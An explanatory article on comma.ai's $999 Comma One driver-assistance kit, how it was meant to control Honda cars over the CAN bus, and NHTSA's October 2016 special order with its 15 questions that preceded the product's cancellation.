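# The Comma One and NHTSA's 2016 special order

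## What the Comma One was and what its maker promised

The Comma One was a $999 add-on kit meant to steer, accelerate and brake certain Honda and Acura cars while the driver kept watch. Comma.ai, a San Francisco startup run by the hacker George Hotz, planned to start selling it by the end of 2016. On 27 October 2016 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, sent the company a letter and a special order, which required it to answer 15 questions about the kit. Hotz abandoned the product the next day, according to Fortune's *This Self-Driving Car Startup Just Shelved Its Device* (2016). About a month later he gave away its successor, the driving software openpilot.

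This kind of technology is called driver assistance. It steers, accelerates or brakes, but a human driver has to keep watching the road and stays responsible for what the car does. Many new cars in 2016 already offered two such functions: adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for the car ahead, and lane keeping assistance, which turns the wheel slightly to keep the car between the lane markings. A system that controls both steering and speed under constant human supervision is Level 2 on the driving automation scale used by NHTSA and the engineering society SAE. Tesla's Autopilot was the best-known example. Tesla built Autopilot into its own cars, whereas the Comma One was aftermarket equipment, which is added to a vehicle after its sale and usually comes from a company other than the carmaker.

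### Origins and launch

Hotz was 26 when he unveiled the kit. At 17 he had found a way to make the original iPhone work with any phone carrier, and Sony later sued him over a hack of its PlayStation 3. According to CNNMoney (2016), he joined Vicarious, an artificial intelligence company, in January 2015 and left in July, hoping to build a new computer vision system for Tesla. Three months of talks with Elon Musk ended without a deal. Hotz said Musk wanted the right to reject the work even if it met every requirement in the contract. In October Hotz bought a 2016 Acura ILX and some cameras and began building his own system in his garage.

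Hotz showed the car to Bloomberg that December and promised to ship a product within a year for less than $1,000, according to The Truth About Cars' *Hotz Cancels Comma One Autonomous Driving Device After NHTSA Information Request* (2016). In January 2016 the California Department of Motor Vehicles sent him a cease-and-desist letter. According to Fortune, he replied that the state's rules for self-driving cars did not apply because his system needed a driver to monitor it constantly and to intervene. He relied on the same argument in October.

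In April, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced a $3.1 million investment in Comma.ai, according to CNNMoney and Quartz. Chris Dixon, a partner at the firm, had ridden in the car and brought in AI experts to inspect it. Comma.ai had four people at the time. It then released a phone app, Chffr, which recorded video of the road and the car's position and sent both to the company as training data. Drivers earned "comma points" for using the app, which had just over 1,000 users by September.

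Hotz presented the Comma One at the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in San Francisco on 13 September 2016. *Comma.ai claims to have packaged the Tesla Autopilot in a $999 aftermarket* (Lambert, 2016) reported the next day that the price was $999 plus $24 a month. The subscription kept the unit running and paid for its mobile data connection. The company's own list of compatible cars, *comma one Supported Cars* (2016), was more cautious than the press coverage. It listed only one model under "definitely", the 2016 and 2017 Honda Civic with Honda Sensing, Honda's package of driver aids. It listed every other Honda and Acura with lane keeping under "probably", including the Acura ILX on which Hotz had developed the system.

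Comma.ai promised to ship the Comma One at the end of 2016, but to very few people. The Drive's *How George Hotz’s $999 Autonomous Driving Tech Actually Works* reported that the first units would go to testers in the San Francisco Bay Area who owned a compatible car and had collected at least 2,000 comma points. In *Comma.ai's $999 Add-On Brings Tesla Autopilot to Other Cars*, Brown (2016) reported that Hotz told the conference audience the kits would be "harder to come by than Kanye West's sneakers".

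### How the kit was to work

The Comma One was a plastic box shaped like a flattened video cassette, with front-facing and rear-facing cameras and a 5.5-inch screen. To install it, the owner would take the rear-view mirror off its mount, clip a cable into the wiring behind it and slide the box into the mirror's place. Hotz compared the job to assembling IKEA furniture. When the driver was steering unaided, the screen would replace the mirror by showing the picture from the rear camera. NHTSA later asked about this arrangement.

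The single cable supplied power and connected the box to the car's CAN bus, the internal network over which a car's computers exchange messages, including steering and braking commands. Any device on a CAN bus can broadcast a short message to all the others. Each message carries an identifier, and the steering computer, for example, acts on messages with the right one. A device programmed with the identifiers and message format can therefore read the car's sensors and operate its controls without the carmaker's help.

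The system used a neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer has written. Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, rode in the prototype in February 2016 and described the method in *comma.ai's neural network car and the hot new technology in robocars*. The network took in camera images and produced commands to adjust steering and speed, with very little conventional code around it. Comma.ai trained it on recordings of people driving. During training, the car also carried a lidar, a laser scanner that measures where objects are, so that the network could learn to locate other cars from camera images alone. The network did not use the lidar when it drove the car.

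The last step was to turn the network's output into CAN messages for the steering, brakes and throttle. On the Honda Civic, a steering message specifies how much turning force the power-steering motor should apply, not the angle of the wheel. So the software has to compare the wheel's actual angle with the target angle and correct the difference many times a second.

The Comma One worked with only a few cars because it had no radar and no motors to turn the wheel or press the pedals. It used the car's own equipment instead, and only cars with factory lane keeping and adaptive cruise control have both a forward radar and steering, brakes and a throttle that a computer can control. Hackaday (2016) gave the built-in radar as the reason for the restriction. Using the car's equipment also helps explain the price, since the buyer had already paid Honda for the expensive parts.

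But the kit would also have whatever limits Honda had set in those parts. Tatarevic (2016) noted in *Bypasses NHTSA, Releases Self-Driving Technology to the Public* that when comma.ai published openpilot, the software had a 25-mile-per-hour threshold on the Acura ILX because of the car's steering firmware. Honda also had no part in the project. In an earlier article, *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel* (2016), Tatarevic objected that Hotz seemed to be improvising the commands he sent over the CAN bus, without working with American Honda to rule out side effects on the rest of the car.

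The driver would have switched the system on with the cruise control buttons on the steering wheel and off by touching either pedal. It would have controlled the steering, brakes and accelerator, which Hotz did not offer separately. The driver could turn the wheel while the system was running. It would not change lanes automatically. Hotz called automatic lane changes "a parlor trick" and argued that they were unsafe without a rear-facing radar, because the short-range ultrasonic sensors that Tesla used would miss a car coming up fast in the next lane.

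### What Hotz claimed in September and in October

At the launch, Hotz said the kit was "fully functional" and "about on par with Tesla Autopilot". He promised a trip from Mountain View to San Francisco, roughly an hour on the freeway, "without touching the wheel". Within days he was more guarded, telling The Drive that the kit was "a fancy cruise control", that it would not make a car fully autonomous, and that the first test version "won't be quite what Autopilot is".

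On 20 October, a week before NHTSA's letter, comma.ai published a blog post, *On the safety and legality of the comma one*. The company opened the post by saying that the kit "will not turn your car into an autonomous vehicle". It classed the product as lane keeping plus adaptive cruise control, which the supported Civic already had, and claimed only to perform these functions much better than Honda did. The company argued that the kit "provides no new functionality" and so should be legal wherever Honda's own system was.

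The September and October claims do not strictly contradict each other. Autopilot was itself a Level 2 system, so a kit could match it and still fall well short of autonomy. The inference from "no new functionality" to "no new legal question" is weak, however. A driver whose lane keeping system performs poorly is constantly reminded to hold the wheel, while one whose system can manage an hour of freeway without a touch gets few reminders and has more time to become distracted, even though a carmaker's brochure would call both systems by the same name. In Robohub's *Robocar recap* (2016), Templeton warned that a Comma One owner who grew complacent, as some Tesla drivers had, could be injured or killed. If the kit was as good as Hotz said, it differed from Honda's system in a way that matters for safety.

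### The two safety guarantees

The October post told drivers that they must still pay attention and that the system did not relieve them of any responsibilities, and then gave two guarantees.

Comma.ai called the first guarantee "enforced disengagements". Pressing either pedal or the cancel button would return full manual control at once. This protects well against a system that stays in control when the driver tries to take over, for instance by continuing to accelerate while the driver tries to brake. But it only helps if the driver has noticed that something is wrong.

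The second guarantee, "actuation limits", held the kit's commands within the same bounds as Honda's stock system to guard against sudden wrong movements. A neural network can misread a shadow or a worn lane marking and call for a sharp turn, and Templeton pointed out that its developers will generally not know why it made a given error. With a cap on steering force, the car drifts instead of swerving, and an alert driver has time to correct it. The cap is valuable because it does not depend on the network being right. The post did not explain how the company enforced either guarantee or give the numerical limits.

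The two guarantees did not cover a failure to brake for a stalled car in the lane ahead. Radars of the period had trouble telling a stationary vehicle from a sign above the road, and Templeton explained that early ones discarded the echoes of anything that was not moving. If the camera software also missed the car, the kit would send no braking command. This would violate neither guarantee, because the pedals would still work and doing nothing lies within any limit on force. Whether the cars collided would depend entirely on whether the driver was looking, and in September Templeton had not yet learned of any measure comma.ai would take to make sure the driver was.

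The company later filled part of this gap. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, an undated comma.ai post about the successor software, lists three principles. The first, which is new, is that the driver must always be paying attention. The company backs it with a camera that watches the driver and a check for hands on the wheel, whereas the 2016 post told customers to pay attention but had no mechanism to enforce it. The other two principles restate the 2016 guarantees. The later post also says that in a Level 2 system "doing nothing is always a safe option", and that drivers must never count on the car to take an action.

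### Test rides and the lack of test data

Comma.ai's blog for 2016 contains no test results for the Comma One. It gives no mileage, no count of how often a driver had to step in, and no results from a trial with ordinary customers. The company published some driving data that August with a research paper, *Learning a Driving Simulator* (2016), but those 7.25 hours of video and sensor readings from an Acura ILX were meant for machine learning research and do not measure the kit's safety. Frank Tobe reported in Robohub's *The delicate balance between brilliance, safety and arrogance* (2016) that, according to Hotz, 750 of the devices were already in use in test cars. These were more likely phones, because according to The Drive, the testers were running the phone app to qualify for a kit. Alex Roy, who wrote The Drive's article, ranked seventh among the testers and had not yet handled a kit.

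The remaining evidence comes from people who rode along, and their accounts are mixed. Templeton found the February prototype clearly worse than Autopilot, though he added in September that it might have improved since. In May, an Engadget reporter judged it almost as good as Autopilot, leaving aside lane changes and reading road signs (*Riding shotgun in a DIY self-driving car*, 2016). Two Reuters reporters had a rougher trip in September. According to a summary by Jeremy Kaplan of Digital Trends, the device stopped tracking other vehicles, and Hotz had to stop and restart both it and the car and take over the steering on a freeway ramp.

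The most favourable account is Roy's second article for The Drive, which he wrote after the cancellation. He thought the prototype worked better than the ten carmakers' systems he had tried the week before and was "theoretically safer". He particularly admired a series of beeps that warned the driver as the system neared its limits, though he heard them just once. He had not found this feature in any other car. It addresses a real weakness of Level 2 systems, the moment of handing back control, but the warning can only sound when the software detects a problem. Roy was also an avowed enthusiast who had hoped to get one of the first kits.

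Rides like these could not have settled the matter even if all of them had gone smoothly. Tesla made this point in *Correction to article* (2015), its December reply to the Bloomberg article. The company granted that a small team can build a demonstration that works on a known stretch of road, but said the hard part is the debugging over millions of miles that takes a system from 99% correct to 99.9999%. Tesla was a competitor with a product to defend, and Templeton had an interest of his own as an adviser to the lidar maker Quanergy. He put the standard for driving by camera at about one dangerous mistake in a million miles, or some 25,000 trips of around 40 miles from Mountain View to San Francisco.

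Hotz could fairly have answered that this standard suits a car that drives itself, and that a supervised system can make mistakes far more often as long as the driver catches them. Its safety then depends on how reliably drivers catch them after an hour with nothing to do, and comma.ai had published no figures on that either.

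## What NHTSA's letter and special order demanded

On 27 October 2016 NHTSA sent comma.ai a letter and a special order. In the letter, which Insurance Journal (2016) attributed to the agency's top attorney, NHTSA explained its concerns to Hotz and advised him to delay the launch. The special order legally required the company to answer 15 questions. Together the documents ran to ten pages, according to The Drive's *Hacker George Hotz Cans His Plug-And-Play Self-Driving Car System*. Hotz posted them on Twitter the next morning, and The Verge's *George Hotz cancels his self-driving car project after NHTSA expresses concern* (2016) confirmed their authenticity.

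### The letter

In a blog post of 20 October, comma.ai argued that its kit should be legal and called it an "aftermarket upgrade", a phrase Hotz had chosen to show that the kit was nothing new. NHTSA used the phrase to establish its authority over him. According to the text that Frank Tobe printed in The Robot Report, the agency replied that such an upgrade "is replacement motor vehicle equipment". That made comma.ai a manufacturer under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which gives NHTSA its powers, and the company had to comply with the Act before it brought the kit to market.

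NHTSA was concerned that the kit would endanger customers and other road users. In a passage set in bold type, it wrote that "we strongly encourage you to delay selling or deploying your product" until the company could ensure it was safe. NHTSA attached no penalty to ignoring this advice.

NHTSA then rejected the company's main defence, that the driver remained responsible for driving. The agency called this assertion "insufficient", because some drivers would very probably use the product "in a manner that exceeds its intended purpose" (quoted in Crowe, 2016, *Comma.ai Cancels Comma One Semi-Autonomous Driving Kit*). Many carmakers relied on the same disclaimer for their own systems (Lienert and Somerville, 2016, *Comma.ai drops self-driving device after warning from U.S. regulators*). Templeton thought the passage must be "very scary for Tesla", but noted that it appears in the cover letter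 and not in the legal demand (Robohub, 2016, *Comma.ai cancels comma-one add-on box after threats from NHTSA*). The demand required Comma.ai to describe what it was doing to keep drivers safe, not to prove that nobody would misuse the kit.

### What the law allowed NHTSA to do

NHTSA could not have denied the Comma One approval, because US law has no approval stage for vehicle equipment. The agency issues the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), binding rules on vehicle equipment and performance, and manufacturers certify their own products' compliance. In reply to a 2005 question from an Arizona police department about right-hand-drive cars, NHTSA explained that it sets standards for new vehicles and new equipment but approves neither. In 2016 no FMVSS covered lane keeping or adaptive cruise control, the kit's main functions.

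Even without a standard, however, NHTSA can order a recall. Under 49 U.S.C. 30118(b), it can require a maker to recall a vehicle or piece of equipment that it determines has a safety-related defect, meaning a fault that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. About five weeks before the letter, NHTSA (2016) published an enforcement bulletin on how this power applies to automated safety technologies. Paul Hemmersbaugh, the agency's chief counsel, signed the bulletin.

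The bulletin relies on *Wheels*, a 1975 case against General Motors in which a federal appeals court held that a product is defective if it fails a significant number of times in normal operation. The court counted failures caused by owners' abuse if the maker could reasonably have foreseen that abuse. For software, NHTSA took the position that a defect exists if the engineering cause of a hazard is known, even if no failures have occurred.

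The bulletin also covers aftermarket software. Some companies and members of the public who commented on the draft had questioned whether software counts as motor vehicle equipment. NHTSA answered that it does, including updates that owners add after buying the car. The agency said it was writing partly for "non-traditional" equipment makers who might not know their duties under the Act. The maker of the Comma One, a four-person startup founded by a phone hacker, fits that description.

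NHTSA's bulletin gives an example of foreseeable misuse, meaning use against the instructions that a maker could have expected, that is close to the Comma One. It says that a semi-autonomous system that lets the driver give up control while the car is moving may pose an unreasonable risk to safety if its design does not account for a distracted driver who suddenly has to take over again. The misuse passage in the October letter applies this reasoning to Hotz's kit. NHTSA stated that the bulletin does not have the force of law, so in a dispute the agency would have had to rely on the Act and the court decisions.

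NHTSA's recall power was of little use in October because comma.ai had not begun selling the kit. But the agency could issue a special order under 49 U.S.C. 30166(g), requiring a named person or company to answer specific questions under oath.

A reader of The Truth About Cars doubted that the agency had any authority yet. The Act defines a manufacturer as someone "manufacturing or assembling" vehicles or equipment, and the reader argued that building a prototype and intending to sell it does not meet that definition. This is a reasonable objection to the letter's description of comma.ai, and no court ruled on it. The objection is weaker against the special order, because section 30166(g) allows NHTSA to question any person, not only manufacturers.

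### The 15 questions

NHTSA's questions, which Tatarevic printed in full, asked how an owner would install the kit, with a copy of the instructions (question 1), and what comma.ai had done to rule out unintended consequences for the rest of the car (question 8). An owner working alone might leave a connector loose or damage the wiring behind the mirror. A less visible danger was that the kit would send commands on the CAN bus alongside Honda's own computers. If the kit commanded acceleration just as Honda's emergency braking commanded a stop, the car needed a reliable way to prioritize the braking. A good answer would have listed every message the kit sent or blocked, and included tests showing that the car's other safety functions still worked with the kit connected, even if it lost power.

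In Question 2, NHTSA asked what the kit's functions were and how they differed from the car's existing ones. This was awkward for comma.ai, which had claimed both to add no new functionality and to do much better than Honda. The company would have had to explain under oath what "better" meant. In Question 3, NHTSA asked how a driver uses the kit and requested the user manual. A driver who believes the kit is on when it is off can crash even if the kit works perfectly.

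In question 4, NHTSA asked under what conditions a car with the kit could operate safely: the types of road, geographic area, speed range, traffic, weather, time of day, and the amount and type of driver input required. Engineers call this an operational design domain. It matters because a system that copes with a dry freeway may fail at a junction or in snow, and the customer cannot tell in advance where the limits are. To be useful, the answer had to give limits that a driver could check, such as "divided highways, in daylight, above 25 miles per hour", and explain what the kit would do when the car left them.

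The part about driver input was probably the hardest to answer. Comma.ai could have answered that the driver must watch the road at all times, but in question 6 NHTSA then asked what the company was doing to ensure safe operation, giving automatic shutoff and owner education as examples. Hotz had part of an answer, having told Jalopnik in September that the kit turned the wheel slowly and with little resistance, so a driver could easily steer back (*The Feds Were Right To Question The Safety*). But this helps only a driver who is paying attention, and comma.ai had announced no safeguard for inattentive drivers.

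In question 5, NHTSA asked for the basis of the answer to question 4, including any testing or analysis. Analysis would have been difficult because the kit drove with a neural network. Templeton wrote that developers can correct an error in such a network without knowing whether the correction will work in other cases. A convincing answer would therefore have relied on testing and given the miles driven in each of the claimed conditions, the number of times a driver had to intervene, and the reasons.

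Tatarevic thought Hotz could take this information from his test car's logs, but they might not have helped him. When the kit malfunctioned on the September ride with Reuters reporters Lienert and Somerville, Hotz blamed an "alpha build", an early prototype. He would have needed newer results to show that the version on sale no longer had these faults. Question 15 invited the company to submit any other evidence of safety.

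In questions 7 and 9, NHTSA asked for every make, model and year that comma.ai supported or expected to support, and what the kit would do in any other car. Carmakers assign CAN identifiers differently, so a message that steers a Civic may do nothing in another model, or may operate something else. The best answer would have been that the kit identifies the car at startup and sends no commands to a car it does not recognise.

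NHTSA also asked when sales would begin and through which retailers (question 13), and when shipping would start (question 14). From the dates, the agency could have worked out how long it had before the kits reached public roads, and the list of sellers would have helped it trace the kits in a recall. These were easy questions for Hotz, who had already told Lienert and Somerville that he would launch a Kickstarter campaign before Christmas and sell through Amazon afterwards.

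### The mirror and the make-inoperative rule

The remaining three questions concerned the FMVSS. Question 10 asked whether comma.ai had analysed or tested the kit's effect on the car's compliance with the standards and, if not, why not. Question 11 asked whether the kit obstructed the rear-view mirror or required the owner to remove it. Question 12 asked for the company's position on FMVSS No. 111, which requires the mirror.

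Losing the mirror makes it harder for a driver to notice a car coming up from behind. The kit's screen was meant to replace the mirror only when the driver was steering unaided, so a full answer would also have covered what the driver would see while the kit was steering or if the screen failed.

The legality of removing the mirror depended on who removed it, so Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicle Company Shuts Down in Fear of Regulation* (2016) goes too far in calling the mirror the "fatal flaw" of the design. Standard 111 applies to the car as the carmaker sells it, and Honda had met it. After the sale, under 49 U.S.C. 30122, manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses "may not knowingly make inoperative" any device installed to meet a safety standard. This rule does not bind vehicle owners. A garage that removed the mirror to fit a Comma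 One would therefore have risked breaking federal law, while an owner who did the same would not, although state law might still require a mirror.

Comma.ai planned for owners to install the kit themselves, which gave it a partial defence. NHTSA considered the company a manufacturer and could have argued that selling a kit with instructions to remove the mirror counts as knowingly making the mirror inoperative. Comma.ai could have replied that the customer removes the mirror. Tatarevic thought the replacement looked illegal but conceded that the screen might have passed as a mirror. Defect law would have applied regardless of who installed the kit.

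### The oath, the deadline and the fines

Comma.ai had to answer under oath, with an affidavit, by 10 November, two weeks after the date of the letter. If it failed to respond, it faced civil penalties of up to $21,000 a day (Insurance Journal gave the figure as $20,000), a lawsuit to compel answers, or both. Engadget's *Geohot cancels his self-driving add-on amid legal scrutiny* (2016) quoted the condition as "If you do not timely or completely respond", so an incomplete answer could also have led to fines.

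If comma.ai had stayed silent for 30 days after the deadline, the maximum penalty at $21,000 a day would have been $630,000, the price of about 630 kits at $999 each. At that rate, the fines would have used up Andreessen Horowitz's $3.1 million investment in 148 days. NHTSA wrote that the company "may be subject to" penalties, so it could have asked for less or for nothing.

The order set no standard that the answers had to meet, so if comma.ai had done no testing, it could have complied by saying so. But NHTSA, which could open a defect investigation, would then have had that admission on record.

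### Whether NHTSA prohibited the sale

NHTSA encouraged comma.ai to delay selling the kit, but neither document prohibited the sale. Comma.ai risked fines for failing to answer the questions, not for launching the kit. It could have answered by 10 November and begun selling the next day without breaching the order, though at the risk of a later recall. Autoblog (2016) read the letter this way, as did Jalopnik and Tatarevic.

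The Reuters report carried by Fortune said regulators had warned that they could prohibit the sale if they found the kit defective. Lienert and Somerville's longer version said comma.ai had to provide proof of safety "or risk having its sale blocked". NHTSA did remind Hotz that it could investigate defects and order recalls, according to the Eno Center for Transportation, but it would first have had to find a defect and give the company a chance to contest the finding. The longer version also makes the order sound like a test that comma.ai had to pass before it could sell the kit. A year later, Fortune (2017) wrongly described the letter as threatening daily fines if the startup "put untested self-driving tech on the road".

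NHTSA did not demand that comma.ai end its marketing, sales or distribution. The agency is explicit when it wants a company to stop selling a product. In 2018 it sent a cease-and-desist letter to the seller of the Autopilot Buddy, a device that stopped Tesla cars from reminding drivers to hold the wheel. According to NHTSA's *CONSUMER ADVISORY*, the agency gave the company until 29 June to certify that it had ended all US marketing, sales and distribution.

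### Special orders to Tesla

Special orders were a familiar tool by 2016. Safety Research & Strategies' *With Rosekind Gone, NHTSA Retreats* describes them as one of the signature enforcement methods of Mark Rosekind, who headed NHTSA at the time and used them to press carmakers to report problems promptly. NHTSA later sent two similar orders to Tesla. In October 2021, it asked about agreements that might discourage drivers testing Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software from reporting safety problems (NHTSA, 2021). In July 2023, it asked about a hidden setting that let drivers use Autopilot for long periods without a reminder to hold the wheel (NHTSA, 2023).

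| | Comma.ai, 2016 | Tesla, 2021 | Tesla, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 15 | 4 | 10 |
| Days to answer | 14 | 20 | 30 |
| Maximum fine per day | $21,000 | $22,992 | $26,315 |
| Product already on the road | No, apart from test cars | Yes | Yes |

NHTSA's 2021 letter to Tesla has the same sentence about fines as the letter to Hotz, except for the amount. NHTSA also warned Tesla that it might refer a failure to answer to the Justice Department, and that falsifying or withholding information could lead to up to 15 years in prison. It capped the total fine at about $115 million in 2021 and $132 million in 2023, each equal to roughly 5,000 days of penalties.

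NHTSA's orders to Tesla also let the company handle difficult questions by giving an estimate if it lacked precise information, or by requesting confidential treatment for commercial secrets.

The covering letters differ more than the orders do. NHTSA explained its concerns about both features to Tesla but did not encourage the company to delay or withdraw either one, although customers were already using them on public roads.

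## The cancellation and the dispute over who was to blame

Hotz cancelled the Comma One on 28 October 2016 in three tweets from comma.ai's account. In the first, he posted NHTSA's letter and complained that he had never heard from the agency before and that "they open with threats. No attempt at a dialog." In the second, he wrote that he preferred building "amazing tech" to handling regulators and lawyers, and added, "It isn't worth it." In the third, he announced the cancellation, promised to explore "other products and markets" and signed off with "Hello from Shenzhen, China".

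Hotz did not announce the cancellation on comma.ai's own forum, according to The Truth About Cars, although its members had been collecting driving data for the company. One member wrote there that NHTSA's questions seemed reasonable and asked whether the project was really over. The next day Hotz phoned Alex Roy of The Drive from China. When Roy asked whether the letter had truly intimidated him, Hotz answered "stealth mode".

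### Hotz's later reasons

Hotz gave a fuller explanation on 30 November, at a press conference where he released openpilot. He blamed the cancellation on a ten-day deadline, backed by a fine of $21,000 a day, over a product "that we weren't even taking pre-orders for", VentureBeat reported. NHTSA wanted the user instructions, and he said he could have gone to jail for a mistake in them. He also said he had no answer to the agency's remark that some drivers would very probably misuse the kit.

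Hotz was milder in a Bloomberg interview. According to autoevolution's *George Hotz's Comma One Becomes Comma Neo, Is Available Online for Free*, he called NHTSA's response "very reasonable" and said the problem was its timing, since the agency was asking for a user manual under oath before he had anything on sale. He said it was "easier to just cancel, and pivot". He told The Washington Post that he could not afford the lawyers he needed to get government approval, and he complained of unannounced visits from California officials. Consumer Watchdog, a safety advocacy group, republished the Post article as *Why A Hacker Is Giving Away A Special Code*.

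The complaint about timing is the strongest of these reasons, since NHTSA did demand finished documents for an unfinished product. The claim of ten days is roughly right, because the two weeks NHTSA allowed contained ten working days. The fear of jail seems exaggerated, because when NHTSA warned Tesla about prison in 2021, the warning concerned falsifying or withholding information, not an honest error in a manual. There was also no government approval for lawyers to obtain.

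### What became of the order

NHTSA's only substantive comment after the cancellation was in an email from its spokesman Bryan Thomas, quoted by Insurance Journal: "Mr. Hotz's decision to cancel the product is his own." The agency declined to comment on comma.ai when Hotz released the software (Korosec, 2016, *This Famous iPhone Hacker Is Releasing His Self-Driving Software Into the Wild*).

No reply to the order, withdrawal of it, or fine has come to light. Tatarevic wrote within days of the cancellation that Hotz had immediately cut off communication with NHTSA, but the 10 November deadline had not yet passed when he wrote. Hotz held his press conference twenty days after the deadline, when the maximum penalty would have reached $420,000. He cited the fines that day as a reason for cancelling but did not say he had received one.

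Rich Jones used MuckRock, a website for filing public-records requests, to ask NHTSA for every document that mentioned comma.ai or Hotz. The agency replied that it had "not located any records responsive to your request". Jones appealed, pointing out that NHTSA's letter to the company was already online, and MuckRock lists the request as awaiting appeal. The search missed the agency's own letter, so it could easily have missed a reply too, and its result is not evidence that comma.ai stayed silent.

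The cancellation did not release comma.ai from the order, which required answers whether or not the kit went on sale. But NHTSA had wanted information about a product that was about to reach the public, and after 28 October there was no such product. The agency most likely let the matter drop.

### Was the letter a threat?

Hotz had some grounds for calling the order a threat. In its first contact with the tiny company, NHTSA demanded answers under oath by a deadline and raised the prospect of daily fines and a lawsuit, when it could have telephoned first. SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site, urged the agency to engage with inventors instead of waiting "with their finger on the termination trigger". But SemiWiki wrongly claimed that NHTSA had found the kit in violation of the Safety Act because installing it meant removing safety equipment. The agency had only asked about the mirror.

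Jalopnik took the opposite view, arguing that NHTSA had given comma.ai a chance to explain its thinking and that a request for information is "exactly what opening a dialogue looks like". Tatarevic had put several of the same questions to Hotz after the September launch, so they should not have come as a surprise. Frank Tobe, writing for Robohub, was unsure whether the letter was harsh but had no doubt that NHTSA was entitled to ask about testing.

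Jalopnik's word "dialogue" understates the demand, since one side had to answer the questions under oath or pay a fine for each day of delay. Still, NHTSA used the same sentence about fines in its 2021 letter to Tesla, which suggests that it was standard legal language and not written specifically for Hotz.

The Eno Center for Transportation, a policy research group, blamed a "communications breakdown" between Silicon Valley and government, which it said usually share the same goals but "speak different languages". It thought most of the questions were "fairly pedestrian" and guessed that the oath and the threat of fines had scared Hotz off. This explanation fits his October tweets well, since a founder with no compliance staff can easily mistake a standard penalty clause for hostility. It is less consistent with his November remarks, because by then he understood the request, called it reasonable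 and still thought cancelling had been easier than answering.

Hotz had already argued with California's Department of Motor Vehicles in January. In the Fortune column *Sorry, Startup Founders, Dealing With Regulators Is Inevitable*, Griffith (2016) wrote that Hotz had been "practically baiting" regulators with his boasts. The company's T-shirts read "I am gonna be so rich".

### Could a small company have answered it?

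Tatarevic went through all 15 questions and concluded that comma.ai could have answered them in a day. He reasoned that a company about to ship a product should already have installation instructions and a manual, and that the test car's logs would supply the rest of the answers. He said the launch was less than a month away, but Hotz had about two months left. Even so, a company that close to launch would normally have at least a draft of the manual.

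In his Robohub post of 31 October, Brad Templeton argued that the questions were hard to answer, especially for a company like comma.ai. He thought Tesla could answer many that comma.ai could not, because Autopilot was not purely a machine learning system and Tesla could afford far more testing. He added that Tesla would do so "not trivially" and would almost surely have to strengthen its measures against inattentive drivers. In 2017, Venkat Krovi, a professor of automotive engineering at Clemson University, described the same difficulty with openpilot, telling Fortune that if a car has not met a certain case before, "it's hard to know how it'll respond to that case".

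Tatarevic and Templeton disagree less than they seem to, because they were addressing different questions. Tatarevic was discussing how to comply with the order, which set no standard for the answers, so even a thin account of the testing would have been enough. A day is optimistic for a sworn statement, but two weeks looks feasible. Templeton was considering what it would take to convince a regulator that the kit was safe, and he was right that a startup with a neural network would struggle to do that.

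He also worried more broadly that regulation favours big companies, which have compliance departments and help write the rules around their own way of working. In another Fortune column, *This Is the Latest Example of Silicon Valley’s Disdain for Regulations*, Kokalitcheva (2016) conceded that some rules clearly protect existing industries rather than their customers, but thought that a company building transportation products could not avoid "regulators and lawyers". She grouped comma.ai with Theranos, the blood-testing company, and Zenefits, whose former chief executive had built software to help staff get around insurance licensing rules. The comparison is unfair to Hotz, who withdrew his product before selling any.

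Templeton argued that a regulator who insists on understanding how a system works may keep a safer one off the road. He gave the example of two imaginary systems. Engineers fully understand the first, which has one safety incident per 100,000 miles. They barely understand the second, a neural network, but it has only one per 150,000 miles.

This is a good argument for judging such systems by their results, but comma.ai had hardly any. John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog told The Washington Post that the company's system had logged roughly 5,000 miles, which he considered useless for judging safety. If incidents happen at random, a system that averages one per 150,000 miles has about a 97% chance of covering 5,000 miles without any. A system that averages one per 15,000 miles still has a 72% chance, so a clean record over that distance would barely distinguish the two.

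Templeton also argued that nobody gets to safety without taking risks. He compared the young companies of 2016 to teenagers, whom society lets drive at 16 although they are dangerous, because they can improve only with practice. But states test teenagers before licensing them, even if Templeton thinks the tests grossly inadequate, and NHTSA's questions were the closest thing to a test that the Comma One faced. Other companies also stood to lose from a bad crash. David Strickland, a former NHTSA official who by then represented a lobbying group that included Google, Uber and Ford, had told Griffith that summer that one player's "unnecessary risk" could turn the public against self-driving cars. His warning was not disinterested, since his clients were large companies with little to gain from a $999 competitor.

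On the cost of lawyers, Roy pointed out that Hotz had more than $3 million in the bank and a leading venture capital firm behind him: "Hotz could have responded to NHTSA. He just didn't want to." Legal help with the 15 answers would presumably have cost a small part of that money. A contested defect investigation could have cost much more, and Hotz may have feared that. But according to The Washington Post, he cancelled within hours of getting the letter, which left him little time to ask NHTSA for an extension.

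Templeton also took the greeting from Shenzhen as the first sign that the new regulations were pushing innovation out of the United States. But five weeks later, Hotz presented the kit's successor in the company's garage in San Francisco.

### Can a maker rely on the driver to pay attention?

comma.ai had argued that the driver remained responsible, but NHTSA rejected this defence because it expected some drivers to misuse the kit. Templeton wrote that the same reasoning would apply to every company, and that telling drivers to pay attention would no longer be enough. He believed that Tesla's Autopilot and Mercedes's Traffic Jam Assist would never have reached the market under this standard.

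A reader who commented on Templeton's post extended the argument to cars in general. Makers of high-performance cars know that some buyers will speed, so by NHTSA's logic those cars should be illegal. But a safe, reliable car doesn't make its owner more likely to speed, whereas a driver-assistance system that works well does make its user more likely to look away. Templeton himself described this effect, which he called the paradox of Autopilot, as one where drivers depend on the system more as it improves, making a horrible crash more likely, and this is a better defence of NHTSA's sentence than anything in the letter.

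Comma.ai could still have offered NHTSA a better answer than a disclaimer, such as a device that checks whether the driver is paying attention. Hotz had an early version by 30 November, when he said his software would tell the driver to take the wheel after six minutes and slow the car if nobody did. The safeguard was crude, since a car at 60 miles per hour covers six miles in that time, but he could have described it in reply to NHTSA's question about safe operation.

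Hotz later moved further towards the agency's view. In *George Hotz*, a Lex Fridman Podcast interview about four years after his talks with Elon Musk, he called Musk's claim that Tesla did not need driver monitoring "stupid". He said that when a system fails only once in a thousand miles, "you absolutely need driver monitoring". He admitted that drivers could still cheat openpilot's own monitoring and said he would not ship a consumer product until that was no longer possible.

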